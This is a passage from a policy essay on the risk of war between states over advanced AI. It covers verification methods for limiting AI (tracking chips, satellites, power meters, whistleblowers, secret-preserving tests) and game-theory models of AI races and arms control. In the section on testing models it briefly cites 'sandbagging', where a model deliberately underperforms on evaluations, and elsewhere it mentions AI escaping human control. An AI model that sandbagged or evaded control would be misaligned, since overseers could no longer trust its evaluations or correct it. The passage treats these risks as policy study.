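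The evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces is much clearer. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) describes a rapid push to build AI into China's military modernisation. A related report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined thousands of procurement requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show demand for military AI, which is different from a race to superintelligence. This demand still matters to Weisiger's argument, because an army that already uses AI widely might be able to exploit a breakthrough sooner.

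Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, but governments clearly take AI in general seriously. CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. This does not show that either government expects a lead that is both decisive and lasting, as Burdette and Demelash's high-risk case requires. Either government could still change its mind quickly. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks reversed the Bush administration's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. A sudden demonstration of a rival's AI could similarly change the policy of a government that had seemed relaxed about AI.

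### What would show the sceptics to be wrong

The lack of a war over AI so far is weak support for the sceptics, because their opponents mostly predict an attack when a decisive breakthrough seems close. The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be an open, peacetime attack by one nuclear power on another's AI facilities to stop its progress. A single attack of this kind would be a strong reason to raise their low estimate, though it would not prove that the estimate had been unreasonable. A covert cyberattack would count for less, since they are mainly estimating the chance of war. So would an attack on data centres during a war over Taiwan, because, as Mueller points out, states may attack AI facilities in wars that have other causes.

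Other observations could show that the argument was failing before any state attacked over AI. Fearon's position would look much weaker if one navy repeatedly located nearly all of another's missile submarines, and new hiding places and decoys did not prevent this. Weisiger's position would be in doubt if a country used a few months' lead in AI to quickly defeat a well-armed opponent that had no time to adapt.

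The most telling evidence about leaders' beliefs would be government documents that described a rival's AI lead as imminent, decisive and permanent, together with orders to prepare strikes. The exercise that CNAS recommends could also provide evidence. If experienced officials repeatedly chose to attack in it, even after hearing Fearon's case, it would be much harder to rely on their restraint in a real crisis.

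## The case that verified limits can remove the fear

Under an agreement to limit AI, each state would accept a limit on what it builds and let the other check. This would not depend on leaders staying sceptical about AI. The limit matters as much as the inspection, because inspection alone can't calm a justified fear or solve the commitment problem. If neither state builds the AI that would shift power between them, both have less to fear.

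The checks would not have to be perfect. In the example of two peaceful states, a state that sees a 40% chance of its rival gaining a decisive advantage will strike first if it puts the risk of being attacked above 12%. If an agreement lets it catch and stop four out of five attempts to gain that advantage, the chance falls to 8%, and the state can tolerate a 52% risk of attack without striking first. That is close to the 57% it could tolerate if it had no fear of a breakthrough.

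Catching an attempt to break the limits doesn't necessarily stop it, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible responses to a serious violation, from abandoning the limits oneself to sanctions and even physical attacks. Some threat of force would therefore remain, but governments would have earlier and better evidence before using force.

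### What an agreement would have to show

A frightened rival would want to know how much computing power a country has, what the country uses it for, what the resulting models can do, and whether anyone is training or running models unannounced. Baker and colleagues propose a procedure to address these concerns. Companies and governments would first confidentially declare their large groups of AI chips and what they run on them. Verifiers would then check that the declarations were true, that the declared work obeyed the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden ones existed.

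A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap in verification. If verifiers would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the state would build a hidden data centre, and the overall chance of catching it would be only 30%.

The procedure centres on chips because they are the easiest ingredient of AI to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and a stolen or secret algorithm takes up almost no space. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. They build partly on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for checking how developers train large models. In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorted methods by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. A state can use some methods alone, some need that country's permission, and some need rules about the hardware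 itself.

### Counting the chips

AI chips are fairly easy to track from the factory because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. A register could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and inspectors could visit random samples to confirm that the chips were where their owners said. These checks would show how much computing power a country had gained, but not how the country was using it.

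Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically possible today. They leave aside questions of law, commerce and sovereignty, which may be harder to resolve than the technical ones. Their scheme would halt production at any factory that nobody could monitor, and a country trying to build its own chip industry would probably resent that.

Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. The other 4.5 million chips belong to Chinese owners, smaller companies and unidentified owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better.

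Some arithmetic shows how much such a gap would matter. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, and a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train. Ten thousand chips would take about 290 days to train it, and a hundred thousand would take about 29 days. The table also gives times for smaller training runs.

| Number of chips | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
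|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| **10,000** | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| **100,000** | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

If only 1% of the chips that Epoch couldn't trace ended up at a secret site and ran at this speed, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The table also shows how often inspectors would need to visit. A country with 10,000 chips could not hide a run of 10²⁶ operations between monthly visits, but a country with 100,000 could start just after one visit and finish before the next.

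Satellites can help find hidden sites, mainly by photographing the cooling equipment that large data centres need. This works today and doesn't require any other country's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is reliable for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may fail for smaller ones. Records of electricity use can point to other suspicious buildings, though many factories also use a lot of power. Whether satellites are good enough depends on how much computation the limit allows, because a site just too small for them to find reliably would need most of a year to perform 10²⁶ operations but only three days to perform 10²⁴.

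Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. They concluded that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous AI needs less computing power. Yet the proposals focus less on this search than on supervising known sites. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but two have no method for finding hidden chips. If countries tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, so the search would at least be a one-off task.

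### Watching what the chips do

The most direct way to learn what a chip is doing is to have the chip record it. Some AI chips already have security features that let them run only approved system software and sign their results with a secret key. Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could issue a certificate confirming that a particular model came from particular code and data. In principle, this gives the clearest view of any method. But one country would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed and physically controls, and such features have a poor security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

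Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, so analysts can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but a tap that caught everything would require new hardware next to the chips. Encryption would defeat a tap unless the owner shared the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that would give verifiers raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster. The method can only cover clusters that verifiers know about.

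Power meters inside a data centre are cruder. If chips draw more electricity than the declared work needs, or the work seems to take too long, the owner may also be running undeclared work. Suppose these estimates have a 5% margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that could hide the work of 5,000, which would need 19 months to do 10²⁶ operations but only six days to do 10²⁴.

Verifiers can also repeat part of the training. The developer keeps a record of how the model changed during training, and the verifiers pick random segments, run them again on computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. This tests whether the declared training happened, using a small fraction of the original computation. It can't show whether the same data centre also did something undeclared, so Baker and colleagues would combine it with power meters. A developer might also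 submit a record of training that never took place, and nobody yet has a complete set of tests to rule that out.

All these methods depend on sampling, and a small sample can be enough to detect cheating. If a country misuses 1% of its chips, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is true whether the country has 100,000 chips or a million. But if it misuses only 0.1%, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

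How much a missed violation matters here also depends on the limit. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, which would take eight years to do 10²⁶ operations but only a month to do 10²⁴.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise misuse whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, the 95% drops to 78%. It also assumes that they never accuse an innocent owner. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 300 checks of an honest country will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A government that treated every alarm as proof would soon be in the same position as the one that attacked on bad intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest milder responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation or a temporary pause in the use of the suspect chips. An agreement that included these steps would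 give a government options other than ignoring a doubtful alarm or attacking.

### What people could reveal

Inspectors are the most familiar method, and countries could send them to data centres now. They can count chips, check that nobody has tampered with the measuring devices and look for undeclared rooms. They can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and they can visit only the places they know or suspect. Arms control offers some guidance on admitting them safely, such as having the host country's officials accompany them throughout. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers what the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might offer AI. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own inspections, as Baker and colleagues note,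 so inspectors would probably supplement spying rather than replace it.

Employees know things that no inspector would find. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under an agreement, verifiers could meet employees regularly and in private, show them the parts of their employer's declaration that concerned their work, and reward anyone who reported a violation. They could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

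If 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will, by the same arithmetic as the check of 300 chips. With 30 people, the chance is only 26%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real colleagues do not. A government that meant to cheat would also choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Each person's chance of reporting may therefore be much lower than 1%, especially in a country that punishes dissent. Baker and colleagues also expect this method to weaken as AI does more of the work of building AI, because fewer people will need to know.

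Personnel-based methods need no new technology, so countries could use them at short notice. They also strengthen the technical methods, since a state that wanted to deceive a power meter or alter a chip would have to tell engineers, who could then reveal it.

### Testing the models together

Even if states could count and monitor every chip perfectly, they would still not know what the models trained on those chips could do. To find out, they would need evaluations that both sides accepted, such as a test of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has confidentially tested a model in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, so part of the technology exists.

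The science of testing is less advanced. Baker and colleagues concede that a test score may not capture what governments want to prevent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an open-ended challenge. As Pruet and colleagues observed, a model may also do much better once its owner gives it more computing power to reason with, so a pass with modest computing power may not be very reassuring.

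Unannounced use is even harder to rule out. Testing a company's products would reveal nothing about a model that the company used only for its own research, or that a government used for cyberattacks. Chip monitoring might detect such use if it needed thousands of chips. But using a model on a small scale takes far less computing power than training it, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use could also be dangerous. They think only the on-chip features and the network taps might detect it. Verified limits are therefore much better suited to easing fears about a rival's next model than fears about how it is using the models it already has.

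### Proving compliance without giving up secrets

No government would hand its best AI to a rival for testing. Several groups hope to avoid this part of the transparency–security trade-off by having a computer examine the secrets and report only the result.

In Baker and colleagues' version, both countries first inspect and approve a testing program. The developer then supplies its model and the verifier supplies its test questions, both encrypted. Special hardware decrypts them inside a protected area, runs the approved program and releases a signed result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The verifier never sees the model, and the developer can't prepare the model for the questions because it never sees them. Since so little information comes out, a dishonest verifier would have trouble smuggling out anything valuable.

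Both countries have to trust the hardware, but chips can be vulnerable. One answer is to run the tests in a separate building, where the verifier would supply and guard the computers and the developer's country would control everything that left, including signals and storage devices. Harack and colleagues propose a similar "mutually verified data center". Measuring devices inside ordinary data centres need safeguards too, because a device that can monitor a chip might also spy on it or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both countries have examined, with experts taking random samples apart to check that nobody has added anything.

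In *AI Verification*, an April 2026 article for Lawfare, Harack argues that verification tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Eric Drexler is also hopeful. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he predicts that AI will first make it much easier to write provably secure software, and that the selective openness Harack describes will follow because it depends on such software. If he is right, building the tools to limit AI may require help from the kind of AI that worries people.

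### Whether the tools would be ready in time

Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify various kinds of agreement now and after five years of serious effort. For rules about what data centres compute, their answer is no today and yes after five years. For rules about AI-enabled weapons, the answers are "very limited" today and "limited" after five years, since few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones. They were optimistic about data centres despite making pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the agreement would have to cover secret military uses.

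Five years may be too long to wait for the strongest methods if Miles Brundage, who contributed to both this study and Baker and colleagues' report, is right about how capable AI will be by the end of 2027. Their development has also been slow to start. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes power monitoring, physical inspection and the analysis of trade data as usable now, but says that the methods most needed for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, still require research.

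An early agreement would therefore have to rely on people, satellites, chip registers and simple meters. These could probably detect a very large secret project, and in the opening example even fairly good detection removed most of the pressure to strike. But they could not verify a limit so low that a few hundred chips would be enough to break it.

### How long the reassurance would last

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues nonetheless propose a very strict limit. Abecassis had suggested moving MAIM's red line to chips and data centres, and this draft treaty shows what that might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips (worth about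 $500,000) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to these sites. Companies could still run existing AI models.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule makes sense in principle. But the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the largest one the treaty would leave unmonitored. To find the data centres that satellites miss, Scher and colleagues would rely on supply records, electricity use, intelligence services, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

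They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and the amount keeps falling as better algorithms get more from the same number of operations. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what used to take 10²⁶, and 10,000 chips could do in 29 days what once took them 290. Verifiers who watched every chip could confirm that a run obeyed the rules without knowing that the resulting model was far more capable than the limit was meant to allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers can combine many small groups of chips for one large run, which makes it harder to exempt small sites.

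Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, as governments already do for nuclear and chemical weapons. This would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a data centre needs land and power, while a better algorithm may come from a few people running small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might check compliance with such a ban, and warns that research on verification could also help evaders.

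Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, but they think verification should let governments understand the most advanced models and prepare defences before similar models become common. If the danger is that AI will help terrorists, a delay of several years could be very valuable. The benefit is less clear if states fear that rivals will dominate them, because that fear could return as soon as the limits stopped working. It would help if states used the time to protect their nuclear forces and build the countermeasures that Fearon describes.

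The limits could also end suddenly. A state with 100,000 chips in monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Its rival would know that something was wrong but would have only a month to respond, and might feel pressure to attack at once. If the state had only 10,000 chips, the rival would have more than nine months. A cap on the total number of chips would therefore do more to prevent a sudden crisis than a rule about how to use them, although it would also cost more.

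Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, everyone would lose some useful AI, and inspections might expose secrets. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### When restraint would serve a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium usually argue that each state would gain by racing whatever the other did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), reaches a similar result with a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AI might produce, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.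 This is a little surprising for repeated play, since players in many games cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to others.

The results of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) also depend on shared danger. Two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states. Winning safely is worth 1. W is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. C is the harm to each state from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and σ is how uncertain the race is.

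Let r be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B, the advantage of hurrying, be 0.15/σ. A state then does better to pause under these conditions:

- If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × r − 1
- If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × r − 1

For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Both pause, even without an agreement, if it would be more than 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, the states are in a stag hunt again. Each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so verification could decide the outcome.

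How good verification has to be depends on C, which is higher when a state is more worried about losing control. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it sees less than a 21% chance that its rival is secretly racing, but if C is 4, it can accept up to 69%. So a government that is only moderately worried will demand strict inspections, while a very worried one could settle for the rough methods that exist today.

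The results are less encouraging if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, but the rival should race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Verification would reveal that the rival was racing but wouldn't prevent it. The rival would need another reason to stop, such as a share of the benefits or the threat of penalties.

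Greater uncertainty about the race makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because hurrying brings a less reliable advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also argues, without the mathematics, that states have more reason to cooperate when they can't be confident of winning. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a moratorium would be easier to sustain if states were unsure which of them was ahead. If so, an agreement might do better to verify that both sides had stopped than to reveal how far each had got.

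In the model, one state still wins in the end even when both pause, only more safely, which limits what we can learn from it about the Hobbesian trap. With W at 1 and the states evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of being dominated by the other even under a perfectly observed moratorium. The model shows when states would rather be careful than fast, but it doesn't remove their fear of each other. It also omits attacks and sabotage, which Root's games include. A real agreement would have to deal with the remaining fear, for instance by settling in advance who could build superintelligence and on what terms, or by delaying it until defences had improved.

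In practice, leaders' judgment of C is what matters. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is growing, citing warnings from leading researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Most of this evidence concerns experts, the American public and Western governments, so it is weak evidence of how China's leaders weigh losing control of AI against losing to the United States. Roussel and colleagues themselves think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

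## The case that openness can make the danger worse

Openness may make two states race harder if it shows them that they are almost level. A state that admits inspectors may also show an attacker where it is weak, and a state with a lead may be safer if its rival doesn't know about it. Yet an agreement to limit AI needs some openness, and many people hope that openness would calm a race even without an agreement.

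### Racing when both sides know the score

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. Each state has a random research capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus s. The winner uses its technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for both states.

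A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is "enmity", or how much the state minds losing. If η is 0.9, the rival's safe win is worth only 0.1 to the state, which is little better than a disaster.

The state that performs better is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If its performance is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

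Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three settings:

- No information: neither state knows even its own capability.
- Private information: each state knows its own capability but not its rival's.
- Public information: each state knows both.

Public information has two opposing effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little reason to skimp on safety, and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are close, both skimp on safety to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

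When each state knows only its own capabilities, rivals never find out that they are closely matched. But weak states still cut corners because they suspect they are behind, even when their rival is just as weak.

Whether public or private information is safer depends on decisiveness, m. In the main numerical example, where μ is 1.44 and η is 0.9, public information is safer when m is below 6, and private information is safer above that. When m is low, luck matters so much that a state gains little by cutting corners, even against a close rival.

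Secrecy doesn't always help much in a decisive race. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas give a disaster risk of about 50% with either public or private information when μ is 1.44. When μ is 2, the risk is about 38% with public information and 30% with private. Under openness, most of the danger comes from races between close rivals, while under secrecy, most comes from races between two weak ones. Doubling the range of capabilities roughly halves the chance that two states are close but cuts the chance that both are weak by about three-quarters.

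The no-information setting is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Real governments usually know something about their own AI's capability, although they may misjudge it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race becomes more decisive as the route to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it pressed ahead despite fears about safety. A race for AI may also be decisive if adding chips reliably produces better AI, but it may not be if progress depends on an unpredictable new idea.

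This suggests that states should start out open and become secretive later. That would be hard in practice, because nobody can measure m, and a state can't take back what it has already revealed.

### From accidents to attacks

The disasters in this model are accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that a state may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they leave that danger out of the model, so neither state can bomb or sabotage the other. Their results therefore don't directly show whether openness makes an attack more likely.

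The pressure between close rivals probably carries over to the decision to attack first. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that models of conflict include a variable for the advantage of attacking. If a small military edge were enough for a successful first strike, two states that knew they were almost level might both feel unable to wait.

The calming effect of a large gap is less likely to carry over to real states. In the model, a laggard that knows it is far behind can only accept defeat, which is worth 0.1 to it if η is 0.9. A real laggard could attack instead. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of restoring a balance worth 0.5 to the laggard and leaves it with nothing if it fails. The attack is then worth 0.15 on average, so the laggard prefers it to accepting defeat. Public knowledge of a large gap could therefore lead to war, even if it prevents an accident.

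A close race might make a deliberate attack less likely because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, a state that thinks it can win may prefer racing to war. In that case, the same information may reduce the risk of accidents while increasing the risk of attack, so governments can't judge openness by a single standard.

The model is a stronger objection to publishing each side's progress during a race than to inspections that check whether both have stopped. Both states in the model are racing. If an agreement barred them from building the technology, learning that they were level would give them no reason to cut corners. Still, inspections that revealed each side's capabilities could make matters worse if the agreement collapsed, because both states would then know exactly how close they were.

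### Why inspections can be dangerous to accept

States spend enormous sums on arms even though they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the main obstacle to such agreements is the transparency–security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole explanation, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in.

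In the model, one state might secretly arm, and the other can respond by going to war or arming itself. For an agreement to hold, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

An invented example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that a state gains 60 by cheating if nobody notices and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. It will be honest only if the chance of being caught is at least 60%. Suppose also that its rival would lose 30 by attacking without any information from monitoring, but that each 10 percentage points of detection reveals weaknesses that make an attack 6 more attractive. The rival will want to attack once detection passes 50%, so no level of inspection prevents both cheating and attack. If each 10 points made an attack only 4 more attractive, the rival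 would keep the agreement until detection passed 75%, and any level between 60% and 75% would prevent both.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, neither state would be worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both would save money. The deeper problem is therefore commitment, because the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to use what it learns.

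Coe and Vaynman's most troubling example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, rather than because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

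The trade-off also affects which weapons states limit. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which each country could count by spying.

The trade-off is worse for a small weapon that a state can make quickly at many sites, because it needs more intrusive inspection than a large one that is slow to build. The trade-off is also worse for a government that is secretive or keeps the weapon close to other secrets. By this reasoning, AI inspections would probably be harder for China to accept than for the United States, and harder for either country at a military laboratory than at a commercial data centre.

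Someone inspecting an AI data centre could learn where its cooling and power supplies are vulnerable, how well its owner protects it, and whether it also serves the armed forces. All of this would help someone plan sabotage. The secret-preserving tests described in the last section can't hide everything an inspector sees on a visit. If they could, Coe and Vaynman's argument would be a reason for optimism.

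Arms control may be rare, but some states have accepted intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, once they judged the trade-off between openness and secrecy to be mild enough. An article in War on the Rocks argues that arms control is possible even when relations are tense, although it must still balance the two. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, summarised by the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible.

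### The arms-control "dead zone"

AI seems to make the trade-off especially severe. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting its military uses. Two features matter most. If civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. If the technology is integrated into much of a country's economy and armed forces, that access reveals more secrets.

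In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could expose other military secrets. The same model could plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army. To tell which, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors with full access to a country's AI might learn much more about its armed forces than they would at a nuclear power station.

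They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship normally has room for a crew, but an AI-controlled cargo ship could carry missiles and still look like a merchant vessel. Civilian drones already need few changes for military use, and AI could speed up the conversion.

Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but they think superintelligence is different. With current methods, building it would require the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. It also does not exist yet, so it is not part of the economy. A state could reduce its exposure further by keeping the chips that train superintelligence away from those that run military AI. Because the danger is so great, they argue, states should be willing to reveal a few secrets to avoid it.

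This argument is convincing if superintelligence comes from a separate government project, but much weaker if it comes from the next version of a commercial model, since the same data centres, staff and software would serve both purposes. Katzke and Futerman also accept that their argument depends on training still needing very large data centres. The argument gives governments a reason to keep the most dangerous research physically separate, so that inspectors can examine it without seeing everything else.

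### A cartel for recognisable weapons

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could digitally watermark military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways people can check. Members would audit each other and share advanced military AI only with countries that followed the rules.

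Governments have sometimes created such differences by accident. Early American and Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets were deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, both countries had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Each side could then tell the other's missiles from its space rockets much more easily.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly join to get access to government contracts, or a say in rules that were coming anyway.

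A watermark can identify a military system, but a cheat could leave it out, so its absence doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe argue that early rules make later deception harder. Iran, for example, found it harder to hide nuclear work because it had already accepted safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such rules would help only if the cartel had auditors who could look for unmarked systems, which brings back the problem of access.

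Separating military AI from civilian AI could also help an attacker. If a country put all its military AI in special buildings with special chips, a rival would know what to hit. But the rival would have less reason to attack civilian data centres, and inspectors could avoid looking inside those centres. Whether the country benefited overall would depend on how well it could protect the military sites.

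A bigger limitation for the Hobbesian trap is that the proposal depends on two conditions. Vaynman and Volpe say that cheating must bring only a limited, short-lived advantage, and that the first state with AGI must not gain an advantage so massive that it could eliminate its adversaries. They expect the leading countries to stay fairly close in capability, which would satisfy both conditions. The cartel might therefore reduce suspicion about drones or AI-guided missiles, but it couldn't reassure a government that expected a rival's breakthrough to be decisive.

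### Helping a rival to copy or catch up

Openness can also help a rival build the technology. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, writes that sharing AI and being open about its development may reduce a rival's hostility but will also tend to make the rival better at attacking. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If disclosure helped it catch up, two states would use the technology instead of one.

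Sharing knowledge can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard if the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange, in which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, a leader cannot get the laggard to stop racing by promising it money. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. This bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between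 the two is neither too large nor too small.

Stafford and Trager thus answer the objection about catching up by making the laggard's strength useful. But a narrow gap between rivals would be dangerous if the bargain failed late in a decisive race, because close rivals cut the most corners in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Sharing is safest when the knowledge has civilian value but doesn't bring a country much closer to the feared breakthrough, a distinction that may be hard to draw with AI.

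### When a rival does not know it is behind

Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty before AGI as a major source of danger, but uncertainty can also protect a state. A government that has not noticed its rival's lead has no reason to attack because of it.

The size of this protection depends on what the government already believes. The government in the earlier alarm example attacks when it sees more than a 25% chance that its rival is near a breakthrough. Suppose there are 100 possible rivals that look identical from outside. The table shows how many the government would attack if all kept their progress secret, and how many if all revealed it.

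| Rivals near a breakthrough | Attacks if all are secretive | Attacks if all are open |
|---|---|---|
| **10 of 100** | 0 | 10 |
| **40 of 100** | 100 | 40 |

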